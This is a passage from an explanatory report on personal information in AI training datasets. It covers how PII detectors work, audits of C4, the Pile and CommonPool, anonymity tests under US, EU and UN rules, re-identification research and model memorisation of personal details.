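A simpler approach is to sort information by its form. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) rejects the usual division into direct and indirect identifiers because it depends on context. The paper instead separates "CODE" types, which have fixed formats (such as email addresses), from "NON-CODE" types, which are free text (such as names and ages). This division fits what search patterns can do better than the 2023 taxonomy does, since that taxonomy puts names and email addresses in the same class,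 but it doesn't indicate risk.

Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, use a specific legal term rather than an umbrella term. They search a Japanese web corpus for "special care-required personal information", a category in Japan's data protection law with eleven types, including medical history, disability and criminal record. Information that is already public still counts. The term makes clear which law they mean, and it has legal consequences because acquiring such information in Japan generally requires the person's consent. They rely on an exception for academic research.

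Even with a precise legal label, the search could still miss protected information. To reduce 2.61 million texts to a manageable number, Minamoto and colleagues first kept only those in which software found a person's name. That step would discard a Japanese version of Record C, even if its details made the writer identifiable and the disease was therefore part of a protected medical history. The statutory list of eleven types was also too narrow. While correcting a language model's labels, the researchers kept finding texts about people's sexual orientation and gender identity that none of the types captured well, so they added their own label.

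## How much personal information do audits find, and what do they miss?

Audits have found millions of email addresses and phone numbers in public text datasets. In CommonPool, an estimated 100 million or more images show faces that the curators' software failed to blur. These figures are mostly extrapolations from small samples, and they cover only what the auditors' tools could find. None of the audits measured how much the tools missed.

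### How the tools work

The simplest tools use regular expressions, which are search patterns that describe the shape of a string. A pattern for IP addresses matches four numbers from 0 to 255 with dots between them, so it would match 203.0.113.47 in Record B, the server log, but also a software version number such as 4.2.10.1. Patterns work best when few other strings have the same shape. Email addresses are easy to recognise because of the @ sign, but the pattern that Subramani and colleagues used for US social security numbers in 2023 matched almost any nine digits in a row.

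A checksum can rule out some false matches. The issuer of a card or account number calculates one or two of its digits from the others, and software can repeat the calculation to check whether a number is plausible. The Luhn algorithm, which credit cards use, doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. A number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. The total for 4111 1111 1111 1111 is 30, so it passes. About one in ten random numbers passes the Luhn check, compared with about one in 97 for the check used by international bank account numbers (IBANs).

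Other rules depend on the surrounding words. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) describe a detector they built at Cisco. Their labelling rules count digits as a credit card number only if the text identifies them as one, so the number in "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" does not qualify. Context can also count against a match, as when a ten-digit number follows the word "ISBN".

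Names follow no fixed pattern, so tools find them with models trained on labelled examples to recognize which words in a sentence are likely to be names. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines pattern matching with a name recognizer of this kind. Newer detectors use trained models for every type of personal information, and some researchers ask a large language model to list the personal details in a text.

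### The 2023 audit of C4 and the Pile

Subramani and colleagues used a broad term but looked for only eight types of personal information: names, phone numbers, email addresses, IP addresses, social security numbers, credit card numbers, IBANs and US bank account numbers. Later audits of text often count only email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

The 2023 audit covered all 365 million documents in C4 and all 211 million in the Pile, an English dataset that combines 22 smaller ones, including research papers, patents and programming forums. The researchers searched both datasets with Presidio and, for six of the eight types, with their own patterns too. They checked 200 random hits from C4 for each type and method, 2,800 in total, to measure precision, the share of hits that are correct. Multiplying the number of hits by the precision gives an estimate of how many are real.

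| Type in C4 | Presidio hits | Precision | Estimated real | Pattern hits | Precision | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,444,683,066 | 52% | 751 million | – | – | – |
| Phone numbers | 19,592,273 | 95.5% | 18.7 million | 22,349,098 | 67.5% | 15.1 million |
| Email addresses | 9,056,833 | 99% | 9.0 million | 8,707,343 | 74.5% | 6.5 million |
| IP addresses | 1,890,090 | 26% | 491,000 | 1,425,070 | 38.5% | 549,000 |
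| US bank accounts | 7,139,838 | 0.5% | 36,000 | – | – | – |
| IBANs | 4,777 | 98.5% | 4,700 | 53,806 | 7.5% | 4,000 |
| Credit cards | 61,405 | 2.5% | 1,500 | 344,771 | 0.5% | 1,700 |
| Social security numbers | 2,352,339 | 0% | 0 | 5,344,044 | 0% | 0 |

The IBAN row shows how a checksum can reduce false matches. The researchers' pattern, which had no checksum, produced eleven times as many hits as Presidio, but the two estimates of real IBANs are close. Most of the extra hits were strings such as ISBNs, hash values and article numbers.

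The estimates for rare types are much less certain than those for common ones. Presidio's 2.5% precision for credit cards means that 5 of the 200 hits were real, so a 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 500 to 3,500. For social security numbers, none of the 200 hits were real, but that is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or roughly 35,000 real numbers among Presidio's hits. C4 certainly contains some, because the researchers found a page listing the social security numbers of dead people, with their names and locations.

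They found that page while looking at questionable websites in the dataset, as part of a separate check of the 100 documents with the most hits. Each had between 999 and 6,888 hits. Besides the phone lists, voter rolls and family trees described earlier, the documents included lists of IP addresses with company names and logs of bank transactions. Of the 100 documents, 57 fell into one of these groups. The rest were mostly lists of product numbers, ISBNs and map coordinates that the tools had wrongly flagged as personal information.

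The estimates are counts of occurrences, not people. An address that appears on fifty pages counts fifty times, and the 751 million names presumably include many repeated mentions of famous people.

Precision also doesn't measure how much a tool missed. Recall, the share of real items that a tool finds, does, but measuring it means reading documents in which the tool found nothing. If C4 contains about 1,500 credit card numbers, there is roughly one for every 240,000 documents, so a team could read for months without seeing one. Hiring many readers would also expose the information to more people, which is why Subramani and colleagues did all the checking themselves.

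### Phone numbers in the Pile

Three years later, Subramani, Ghate and Diab searched the Pile again with new patterns and rules. To compare their detectors with those from *What's In My Big Data?*, they checked 250 hits per type from each set, or 1,750 in total. Of the 1,000 hits from the new detectors, 483 were correct. Judging by the paper's percentages, these were 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses and 142 phone numbers.

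| Type in the Pile | Pattern hits, 2023 | Hits, 2026 | Expected real, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 13,827,399 | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 |
| IP addresses | 9,334,985 | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 |
| Phone numbers | 74,421,644 | 1,275,862 | 278,332 |
| Phone numbers with +1 | not separate | 172,326 | 28,987 |

The two audits of the same corpus found similar totals for email addresses, but the number of phone matches fell by 98%. Both phone patterns match ten digits in groups of three, three and four, with optional punctuation. The 2023 pattern could match them anywhere, including in the middle of a longer number. The 2026 pattern requires a space before the number and no digit after it.

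The newer detector then discards a match if the 20 characters before it include a word such as "patent", "grant" or "tracking", or if the preceding text contains too few letters. It also checks that the area code exists and that the next three digits are valid in the North American numbering plan, and removes placeholders such as 1234567890 and the first ten digits of pi. The researchers still had to watch for coincidences such as 2147483647, the largest value of a common type of computer integer, which looks like a Dallas phone number.

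The paper doesn't report how many matches each rule removed, so it's hard to tell exactly how much of the drop comes from narrower formats and how much from false positives. Based on the manual check, about 1 million of the 1.28 million remaining hits were probably not phone numbers, which accounts for the last step of the drop. Most of the 73 million that disappeared earlier were probably false positives too, because the patterns from *What's In My Big Data?*, which did not check for a following digit, had a precision of nearly zero for phone numbers in the Pile.

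This suggests that precision in one corpus can be a poor guide to precision in another. The 2023 paper did not check any hits from the Pile, but its authors expected the tools to be about as accurate there as in C4. At C4's precision of 67.5%, 50 million of the 74.4 million hits would be real phone numbers, about 180 times the 2026 estimate. The Pile contains a lot of mathematics, patents and code, so it's not surprising that many of its ten-digit strings aren't phone numbers.

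The newer rules also discard some real phone numbers. British and Indian numbers are unlikely to pass a check for North American area codes, and the C4 audit found long lists of mobile numbers from several countries. The detector also treats "#" and "ticket" as signs of a reference number, so it would discard a number that follows "Phone #:" and could discard a theatre's ticket line. Presidio flagged 23.2 million phone numbers in the Pile in 2023. If even a tenth of those were real, there would be about eight times as many as the 2026 estimate of 278,000. That figure is best understood as an estimate of the real numbers that the new detector accepts, and the Pile may contain many more.

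### The 2025 audit of CommonPool

Hong and colleagues had to search images as well as text, so they ran optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in an image, on a random 12.8 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion samples. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. It also flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so the researchers counted an item only after looking at it themselves.

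#### Résumés

To find résumés, the researchers searched the OCR text for words such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". The search returned 3,770 samples, and 3,634 of the images were still available. After removing illegible images, obvious fakes and images that weren't résumés, they had 805. They then searched for each writer online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news report matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year. That left the 168 résumés mentioned earlier.

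The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so its count of 168 gives a best estimate of 168,000 for the whole. The uncertainty in the sample count is roughly its square root, about 13, which would give an ordinary 95% interval of 143,000 to 193,000 for the dataset. The paper's interval is wider, at 136,000 to 200,000, because the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction to account for making several estimates at once.

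Even the upper figure could be too low, because the interval covers only sampling error. The search missed résumés that the OCR software couldn't read and those that used none of the English keywords. A search of the captions produced around 14,000 further samples, too many to check by hand. The matching step also excluded 637 legible résumés, many of which may describe real people without public profiles. If all 805 résumés were genuine, the total for the dataset would be about 805,000. These are numbers of images, and some people's résumés appear more than once.

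Requiring an online match made the researchers confident that the 168 writers exist, but this test is stricter than any of the legal definitions. A résumé with a name and home address is personal data under the UN definition even if its writer doesn't use LinkedIn.

#### Faces

CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by blurring faces. They ran a face detector called SCRFD on every image and published the position of each face it found. The download script blurs those areas unless the user turns this off. The published positions could also help someone extract the faces. In the curators' tests, SCRFD was less accurate than Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition.

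Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected at least one face and SCRFD detected none. They looked at these images and found real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234. If that rate held across the whole dataset, SCRFD would have missed real faces in about 109 million images, with a 95% interval of 100 to 119 million.

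This is a lower bound on SCRFD's failures because Rekognition also misses some faces and because the researchers did not count the roughly 1,500 images in which SCRFD found at least one face but Rekognition found more.

The estimate is less reliable for judging how many identifiable people remain. In most of the 854 images, the face covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, which is often too small to recognise. The estimate also covers all 12.8 billion rows, but more than a fifth of the links no longer work, so someone downloading CommonPool now would probably get fewer unblurred faces. Still, some of the images were clear, 52 came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At that rate, CommonPool would include about 6 million images of young children with unblurred faces.

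SCRFD also missed faces in samples that reveal sensitive details about named people. Of the 142 samples that linked a full name to religion, race or sexual orientation, 139 showed a face, and SCRFD missed the faces in 20 of those 139.

#### Hidden metadata

Some of the information was in Exif tags, fields in an image file where cameras can store details such as the time, place and owner's name. It was not in the captions or the visible images, so an audit of captions alone would miss it. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags, and the researchers examined 5,000 of them. Of those, 28.6% gave a precise latitude and longitude, which suggests about 29 million such images in the full dataset. Around 6% of the images with a precise location also contained a full name.

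### Newer detectors

Researchers have released several trained detectors since 2025, along with benchmarks to test them. Most benchmarks use synthetic text, so their creators know where every invented name and number is and can measure recall. Many report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of information. Presidio's F1 was 0.20. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, scored 0.51, and the large language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and 0.64. The differences were larger for the most sensitive types, such as health, religion and criminal records. Presidio found 7% of these items, while the two language models found 74% and 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such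 as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number.

Real text might be harder for the language models than synthetic records, which, as Vats and colleagues acknowledge, tend to state a person's religion or illness in obvious words. Record C, the unsigned health post, names the disease, but many people describe their symptoms without naming the condition.

Scores also depend heavily on how many types of personal information a benchmark includes. *PIIBench* (2026), which combines ten public datasets and has 48 types, reports that all eight systems it tested scored an F1 below 0.14, largely because no system covered more than a small fraction of the types.

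Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a correct answer, so a tool's detection rate means little without the definition used to measure it. Hsu and Berlin found that one popular dataset, AI4Privacy, labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. When they relabelled the dataset under written definitions that required supporting context, most of the original labels for passport, tax, credit card, driving licence and social security numbers disappeared. Their detector found 92% of the social security numbers under the new labels but 24% under the old ones, even though its output was the same. Two language models reviewed samples of the disputed labels and agreed with the new definitions about 70% of the time, so the old labels weren't simply mistakes.

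#### Languages other than English

Most audits have concentrated on English, and the newer tools are often weaker in other languages. Hsu and Berlin measured recall for their detector and NVIDIA's on credit card, social security and tax numbers covered by both sets of labels. Their detector found all of these numbers in English and Dutch and at least 97% in four other European languages, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's found a smaller share in every language they tested.

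*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tested Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The filter scored around 0.6 on customer-support messages in English, French, German and Spanish. On a test of people's names in news and encyclopedia text, its average F1 was 0.21 for languages in the Latin alphabet, 0.04 for Farsi and 0.03 for Ukrainian. The low scores may be partly by design, since the filter is meant to find private people and encyclopedias mostly name public figures. But that wouldn't explain why it did much worse in Farsi and Ukrainian than in Hindi, where it scored 0.27.

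Scores also vary by type of information. Across the benchmarks, Uppala found averages of 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for names. So even a trained model does best on the types that pattern matching already detects fairly well.

Combining methods can improve detection. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) tested a hybrid system in 13 locales and reported a recall of 0.61, which means the system missed about two items in five. Recall was 0.44 for language models without special training and 0.36 for name recognizers. The comparison favours the hybrid, which its developers designed for a fixed list of more than 300 types of PII.

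#### Are trained detectors too slow for training data?

Subramani, Ghate and Diab used patterns because they considered tools like Presidio too slow for a training corpus, but that argument is weaker now. Hsu and Berlin's detector processed about 60 chat messages per second on one graphics processor. If each web page took as long as a chat message, it could process C4 in about 71 days on one processor, or the 39.1 billion *CuraWeb* documents in about a week on a thousand. That would be a modest cost for a company that trains large models, but not for most university groups.

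Some dataset builders have started using trained detectors. For example, *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) scanned all 93,695 rows of its collection of scraped web content with Privacy Filter and eight patterns for passwords and similar credentials.

### Which of the six records would a tool flag?

The table below gives likely results for three kinds of tool, based on the types of personal information each one looks for. The first column covers the email, phone and IP address patterns from the 2026 audit, and the last shows what to expect from a language model looking for the 51 types in REDACT. The results for the three images apply if OCR software has already extracted any text.

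| Record | Patterns | Privacy Filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: name and email address on a chess club's page | Email address | Name and email address | Name and email address |
| B: server log line with an IP address and time, pasted into a forum | IP address | Possibly the IP address | IP address |
| C: unsigned post about a rare disease | Nothing | Possibly the town | Disease, job and town |
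| D: captioned news photograph of a minister | Nothing | Probably nothing | Name and job title |
| E: résumé with children's names and birth dates | Nothing, unless it includes an email address or phone number | Names, address and birth dates | Names, address, birth dates and career |
| F: map of a minority's villages | Nothing | Nothing | Possibly place names and ethnicity |

Like a state breach-notification law, the patterns cover a closed list of items, but the lists differ. The patterns match contact details that the Massachusetts law leaves out, but not the social security and account numbers that it protects. The 2023 audit did search for those numbers, but almost every hit was wrong. An audit that relies on patterns therefore does not show whether a dataset contains the information that would require a company to notify people after a breach.

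Privacy Filter is closer to California's law in one respect. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) defines most of the filter's eight labels in terms of a "private person". An address or phone number counts if it belongs to a private person, and an IP address counts if it identifies one or is for a private audience. The minister in Record D would probably not qualify as a private person, although the federal and UN definitions both cover officials. California's exclusion depends on how information became public, whereas the filter has to predict from the text whether someone is a public figure. It might therefore miss a minister's leaked home address, which California would probably protect. De Bourcy and colleagues warn against using the filter as "a legal determination system".

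A language model given a long list of types of personal information comes closest to the federal and UN definitions, because it can recognise an illness or a job as well as a number. It would probably flag all three revealing details in Record C. But it would list them separately, as it would for a post by a nurse in London with asthma, whom nobody could identify from those facts. Whether the details identify anyone depends on information outside the document.

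A tool could test this by trying to identify the writer, as the AI agents described earlier did for forum users. Testing all of C4 would cost about $365 million at $1 per document, the low end of what those searches cost. The test would also produce a list of the people behind anonymous posts, which could do more harm than the dataset.

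## Can a dataset, or a model trained on it, stop being personal data?

Most data protection laws stop applying to data once nobody could realistically connect them to a person. US laws mostly call such data "de-identified", while European law calls them "anonymous", and the tests differ. Deleting names from scraped text often isn't enough to meet either test, because the remaining details can still identify someone. Whether a trained model contains personal data is less settled, and authorities in Europe and California have given different answers.

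### Exit tests for an unsigned post

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has the most mechanical test. Under its "safe harbor" method, a hospital or insurer must remove 18 types of identifier of the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email and IP addresses, full-face photographs, places smaller than a state, and all parts of a date except the year. The first three digits of a zip code can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from the remaining data.

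HIPAA doesn't apply to Record C, the forum post by a school bus driver in Eskmouth who has Fabry disease. If a doctor had written the same facts in a patient's file, safe harbor would remove the town, but the disease could stay, and probably the job. By the usual estimate, Fabry disease affects one man in 40,000 to 60,000, so a state with 10,000 school bus drivers is unlikely to have more than one who has it, and the file would probably still describe a single person. The last of the 18 types of identifier is "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and a cautious hospital might decide that the job and disease together are such a characteristic.

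Under HIPAA's alternative method, a statistical expert must determine that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the analysis. The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for "very small". Because the risk depends on the recipient, the same expert could approve a file for a secure research database but not for a public dataset.

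Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, information is "deidentified" only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. For the information to qualify, the business that holds it must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules.

The contract condition is a problem for open datasets. Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's curators released its table of links and captions under a CC BY 4.0 licence, and that users had downloaded it and related datasets 2.2 million times. The licence allows commercial use and does not require users to agree not to re-identify people. If a business published even a carefully cleaned dataset on those terms, the dataset would probably not meet California's definition.

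Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, an introductory passage that courts use to interpret the law, information is anonymous if the person is not, or is no longer, identifiable by any means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. The test has no list of identifiers and doesn't require a promise not to re-identify people. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but someone keeps the key, aren't anonymous if someone could realistically use the key to attribute them to a person.

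The United Nations bulletin for the Secretariat doesn't define anonymous data. It lists anonymisation as one possible safeguard, alongside encryption and other techniques. To decide whether a record is anonymous, an official would therefore have to apply the bulletin's definition of an identifiable person, including its "means likely to be used" test. A record that identifies no one under that test can still be subject to the bulletin if it counts as non-personal data in a sensitive context. For example, a note that several drivers at one depot have a hereditary disease could fall into this category because it might identify none of them but could put all of them at risk of losing their jobs.

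Unlike a hospital file, scraped text is often still online in its original form. If a curator deletes "Eskmouth" from Record C and leaves the rest, anyone with the dataset can search for the remaining words and may find the original post, with the town's name still in it. Paraphrasing would make the search harder but would also change the text the curator wanted to keep.

The table below compares the tests, treating Record C as if each law applied to it.

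| Test | What has to be true | Record C as posted | Record C without the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA safe harbor | The organisation has removed 18 types of identifier and doesn't know of a way to identify the patient | Fails | Passes, unless the job and disease count as a unique characteristic |
| HIPAA expert method | An expert finds the risk "very small" | Very likely fails | Depends on the recipient |
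| California | Nobody could reasonably link it to a consumer or infer something about one, and the business makes the required commitments | Fails | Doubtful; fails in an open dataset with no promise against re-identification |
| GDPR | Nobody could identify the writer by means reasonably likely to be used | Probably fails | Probably fails while the original is online |
| UN Secretariat | Nobody could identify the writer by "means likely to be used" | Probably fails | Probably fails while the original is online |

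### Who has to be able to identify the person?

Recital 26 refers to the controller "or another person", and lawyers have long disagreed about which other people count. Ulrich Baumgartner, a practising lawyer, describes two positions in IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*. Under the "absolute" approach, which he attributes to the EU's data protection authorities, information is personal data for everyone if anyone can link it to a person. Under the "relative" approach, the same information can be personal data for one holder but not for another.

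The EU's Court of Justice considered the question in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing visitors' IP addresses. The website operators could not match the addresses to visitors, but the visitors' internet providers could. The Court held that an address was personal data for a website operator that had legal means of obtaining the provider's information. German law seemed to offer such means after a cyberattack, when the operator could ask the authorities to get the information from the provider. Means would not count if they were illegal or required disproportionate time, money and labour.

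*Breyer* suggests that the log entry in Record B may have been personal data for whoever ran the server in 2019. It may not be personal data for a company that later scrapes it from a technical forum, because that company has suffered no attack and has no obvious way to obtain the provider's records.

The Court went further in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them it would do this. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". The comments might therefore not be personal data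 for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to find out who wrote them.

This did not excuse the SRB. The Court held that the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, so it depends on whether the SRB could identify them, which it could. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

According to another passage in the judgment, which favours a broader reading, data that an organisation can't connect to anyone may become personal if the organisation makes them available to someone who can. The Court had held something similar in *Scania* (2023), a case about vehicle identification numbers. Baumgartner reads these rulings as applying the GDPR only to the transfer, while the data protection authorities read them more broadly.

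The relative approach makes less difference for most scraped text than it did for Deloitte. The SRB kept the key to its codes in its own files, but the information that could identify the writer of Record C, such as a newspaper interview, is on the open web, where any company that holds the dataset can find it. The approach matters more for records like B, whose key is in a private database.

### The Digital Omnibus

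In November 2025 the Commission proposed to write the relative approach into the GDPR. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend many of the EU's digital laws at once. It would leave the existing definition of personal data in place and add three statements, which Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) quotes in full. In substance, they are:

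- Information about a person isn't necessarily personal data for one organisation just because another organisation can identify that person.
- It isn't personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person by means which that organisation is reasonably likely to use.
- It doesn't become personal data for that organisation just because a possible later recipient could identify the person.

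Supporters argue that most of this is already law. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, describes the change as codifying an "entity-specific approach" consistent with Recital 26 and the Court's rulings. Baumgartner agrees, and argues that authorities and many lower courts have ignored those rulings for years, so organisations that relied on the rulings risked fines.

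He also gives a practical reason for the statement about later recipients. The EU's Data Act requires some companies to share technical data, such as readings from a connected device, with users and third parties. A company that can't link the readings to anyone rarely knows whether the recipient can, so it risks breaking the GDPR if it shares the data and the Data Act if it refuses.

The data protection authorities want legislators to reject the change. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, argue in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the additions "clearly go beyond" the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also object to a related plan to let the Commission decide by implementing act, a form of secondary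 legislation, when pseudonymised data stop being personal. They say that decision affects the scope of the whole law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that letting some pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR for particular organisations would undermine legal certainty.

Privacy World, a law firm's blog, takes a position in between. It defends the relative approach as the Court's settled view and attributes most of the uncertainty to the wording. But it accepts that focusing on identification can miss people whom a company singles out without learning their names. For example, an advertising company could use a persistent number to track a device for years and decide what its owner sees, while maintaining that it can't identify the owner. Privacy World suggests that the new wording explicitly cover singling out.

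The supporters seem right that data can be personal for one holder and not for another, since the Court held almost exactly that in *SRB*. The claim that the proposal only restates the law is much weaker for later recipients. Baumgartner himself writes that a Commission representative confirmed that the proposal's statement about them is aimed at "overruling" the Court. The Commission's wording counts only the means of "that entity", while Recital 26 includes those of "another person".

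The difference could be large for open datasets. Suppose a university group publishes unsigned forum posts and does not intend to identify the writers. Under the authorities' reading of *SRB*, the posts are personal data for the group if someone who downloads them could realistically identify the writers. Under the proposal, the group could argue that downloaders' ability to do so is irrelevant. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a summary by the European Parliament's research service, describes the redefinition as a way to give AI companies "greater flexibility" in using data.

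Member state governments have opposed the new definition since February 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that they had agreed a negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the GDPR's existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify when someone is identifiable. Part of the dispute could therefore resume over that wording.

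*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the latest development a step in completely the wrong direction. Negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position. Its members have proposed many changes, and *Ranking*, from the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 of their amendments on the GDPR and online tracking. Until the institutions agree, the existing definition applies as the Court has interpreted it.

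### How easily can people be traced?

All of these tests depend on how hard it is to connect data to a person. In the best-known estimate, Latanya Sweeney used the 1990 census to estimate that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the exercise in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got a smaller majority, 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census.

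To identify a person from a unique combination of details, someone still needs a list that connects the combination to a name. Sweeney matched a voter roll to hospital records without names and found those of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. The voter rolls in C4 could be used the same way if they include birth dates.

HIPAA's safe harbor method makes this combination less specific by reducing the birth date to a year and the zip code to three digits. With about 900 three-digit areas, two genders and 80 birth years, there are some 144,000 combinations. More than 330 million people share them, an average of about 2,300 people per combination. Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky tested the method in *Harder Than You Think* (2011) by comparing about 15,000 patient records with commercial data, and correctly identified two patients.

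That result is reassuring for short tables, but much less so as the number of details grows. Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic details would re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A long forum history can easily contain 15 details about its writer, and it has no date or location columns that a curator could reduce to a year or a region.

Language models have made such details much easier to use, as Lermen and colleagues and Wen and Li showed on test sets they had built. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) examined a real release of interviews about AI, which Anthropic had published without the participants' names. Li used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, and so to their authors. Scientists are easier to trace than most people because they publish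 under their own names, but the result shows that participants in a professional release can be identified this way.

A model can also infer things about a writer without finding out who they are. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. Current models are far more capable.

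Images can reveal traits in a similar way. Hong and colleagues note that models trained on CommonPool with faces blurred could still classify people's race and gender significantly better than chance. The curators suggested that the models used cues other than faces, or that the blurring had missed some faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed faces in at least 100 million images.

Whether such guesses matter depends on which law applies. California's definition of deidentified information excludes anything that someone could reasonably use to infer information about a particular consumer. Under the GDPR, a guess that an unknown writer is a nurse in their forties matters only if it helps to single the writer out, as a few accurate guesses may do in a small town.

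Recital 26 also requires an assessment of anonymity to consider technological developments. A dataset can therefore stop being anonymous after its release, when the curator cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

### How much do models memorise?

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model doesn't keep its training text as a searchable file, but training sometimes enables it to reproduce a passage from that text exactly, which researchers call memorisation.

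Subramani, Ghate and Diab measured this with the 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers that they had checked by hand in the Pile. They used six models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. For each item, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text that came before the item in the original document. The model continued the text by always choosing the most likely next token. An item counted as reproduced only if every character was correct.

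The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. Judging by the paper's percentages, that is 66 and 13 items.

| Model size | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
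| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The rates for email and IP addresses rise with model size, then level off between the two largest models. The phone number rates are too uncertain to show a trend, since each represents one to four phone numbers.

The researchers also scored partial matches. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn the model's output into the real item, divided by the item's length, and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect copy scores 1. The largest model still averaged 0.34 when given only ten tokens of the preceding text. Its scores were similar about halfway through training, so stopping earlier would not have solved the problem. Models reproduced area codes about five times as often as full phone numbers, and an area code can reveal roughly where someone lives.

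Some of these matches may be good guesses. An address like marta.lindqvist@example.org is easy to guess if the name and the club's domain appear just before it, and the main experiment has no comparison with addresses that the models had never seen. The researchers also drew their sample from five categories of text to cover a range of sources, so 13.6% is not an estimate for all the personal information in the Pile.

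The prompts came from the training documents, and anyone who has a document already has the address in it. The experiment is therefore a better measure of what the models retained than of what a stranger could extract from them. The Pythia models are also small and old by current standards. Subramani, Ghate and Diab chose them because their training data is public, and few developers publish theirs. OLMo, another open family, was less suitable because its curators had filtered personal information from the data.

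Hong and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recovered memorised training data, including PII, from ChatGPT and got the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen to produce near copies of training images. They also point out that a model trained on a dataset containing PII won't necessarily leak it.

Removing personal information from training data should reduce memorisation, but its effects extend beyond the people whose data is removed. In a 2025 study, Borkar and colleagues found that adding some people's details to the training data could increase a model's memorisation of other people's details, by a factor of up to about 7.5 in their experiments. They also found that later training on similar-looking details could make the model reproduce details it had seen earlier but had not seemed to memorise.

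Removing data can have a similar side effect. When Borkar and colleagues removed some people's details and retrained the model, it memorised other people's details that had previously seemed safe. A person who asks a developer to delete their email address might therefore expose someone else's. Subramani, Ghate and Diab cite the same study as evidence that better filtering also protects items the filter misses. Both can be true, since thorough filtering can reduce memorisation overall even if a particular removal causes the model to memorise someone else's details. A developer would have to test the retrained model to find out whether this had happened.

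**Differential privacy**, one of the safeguards in the UN bulletin, limits memorisation during training. The developer adds random noise so that no single record can change the result much. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a training method M must satisfy

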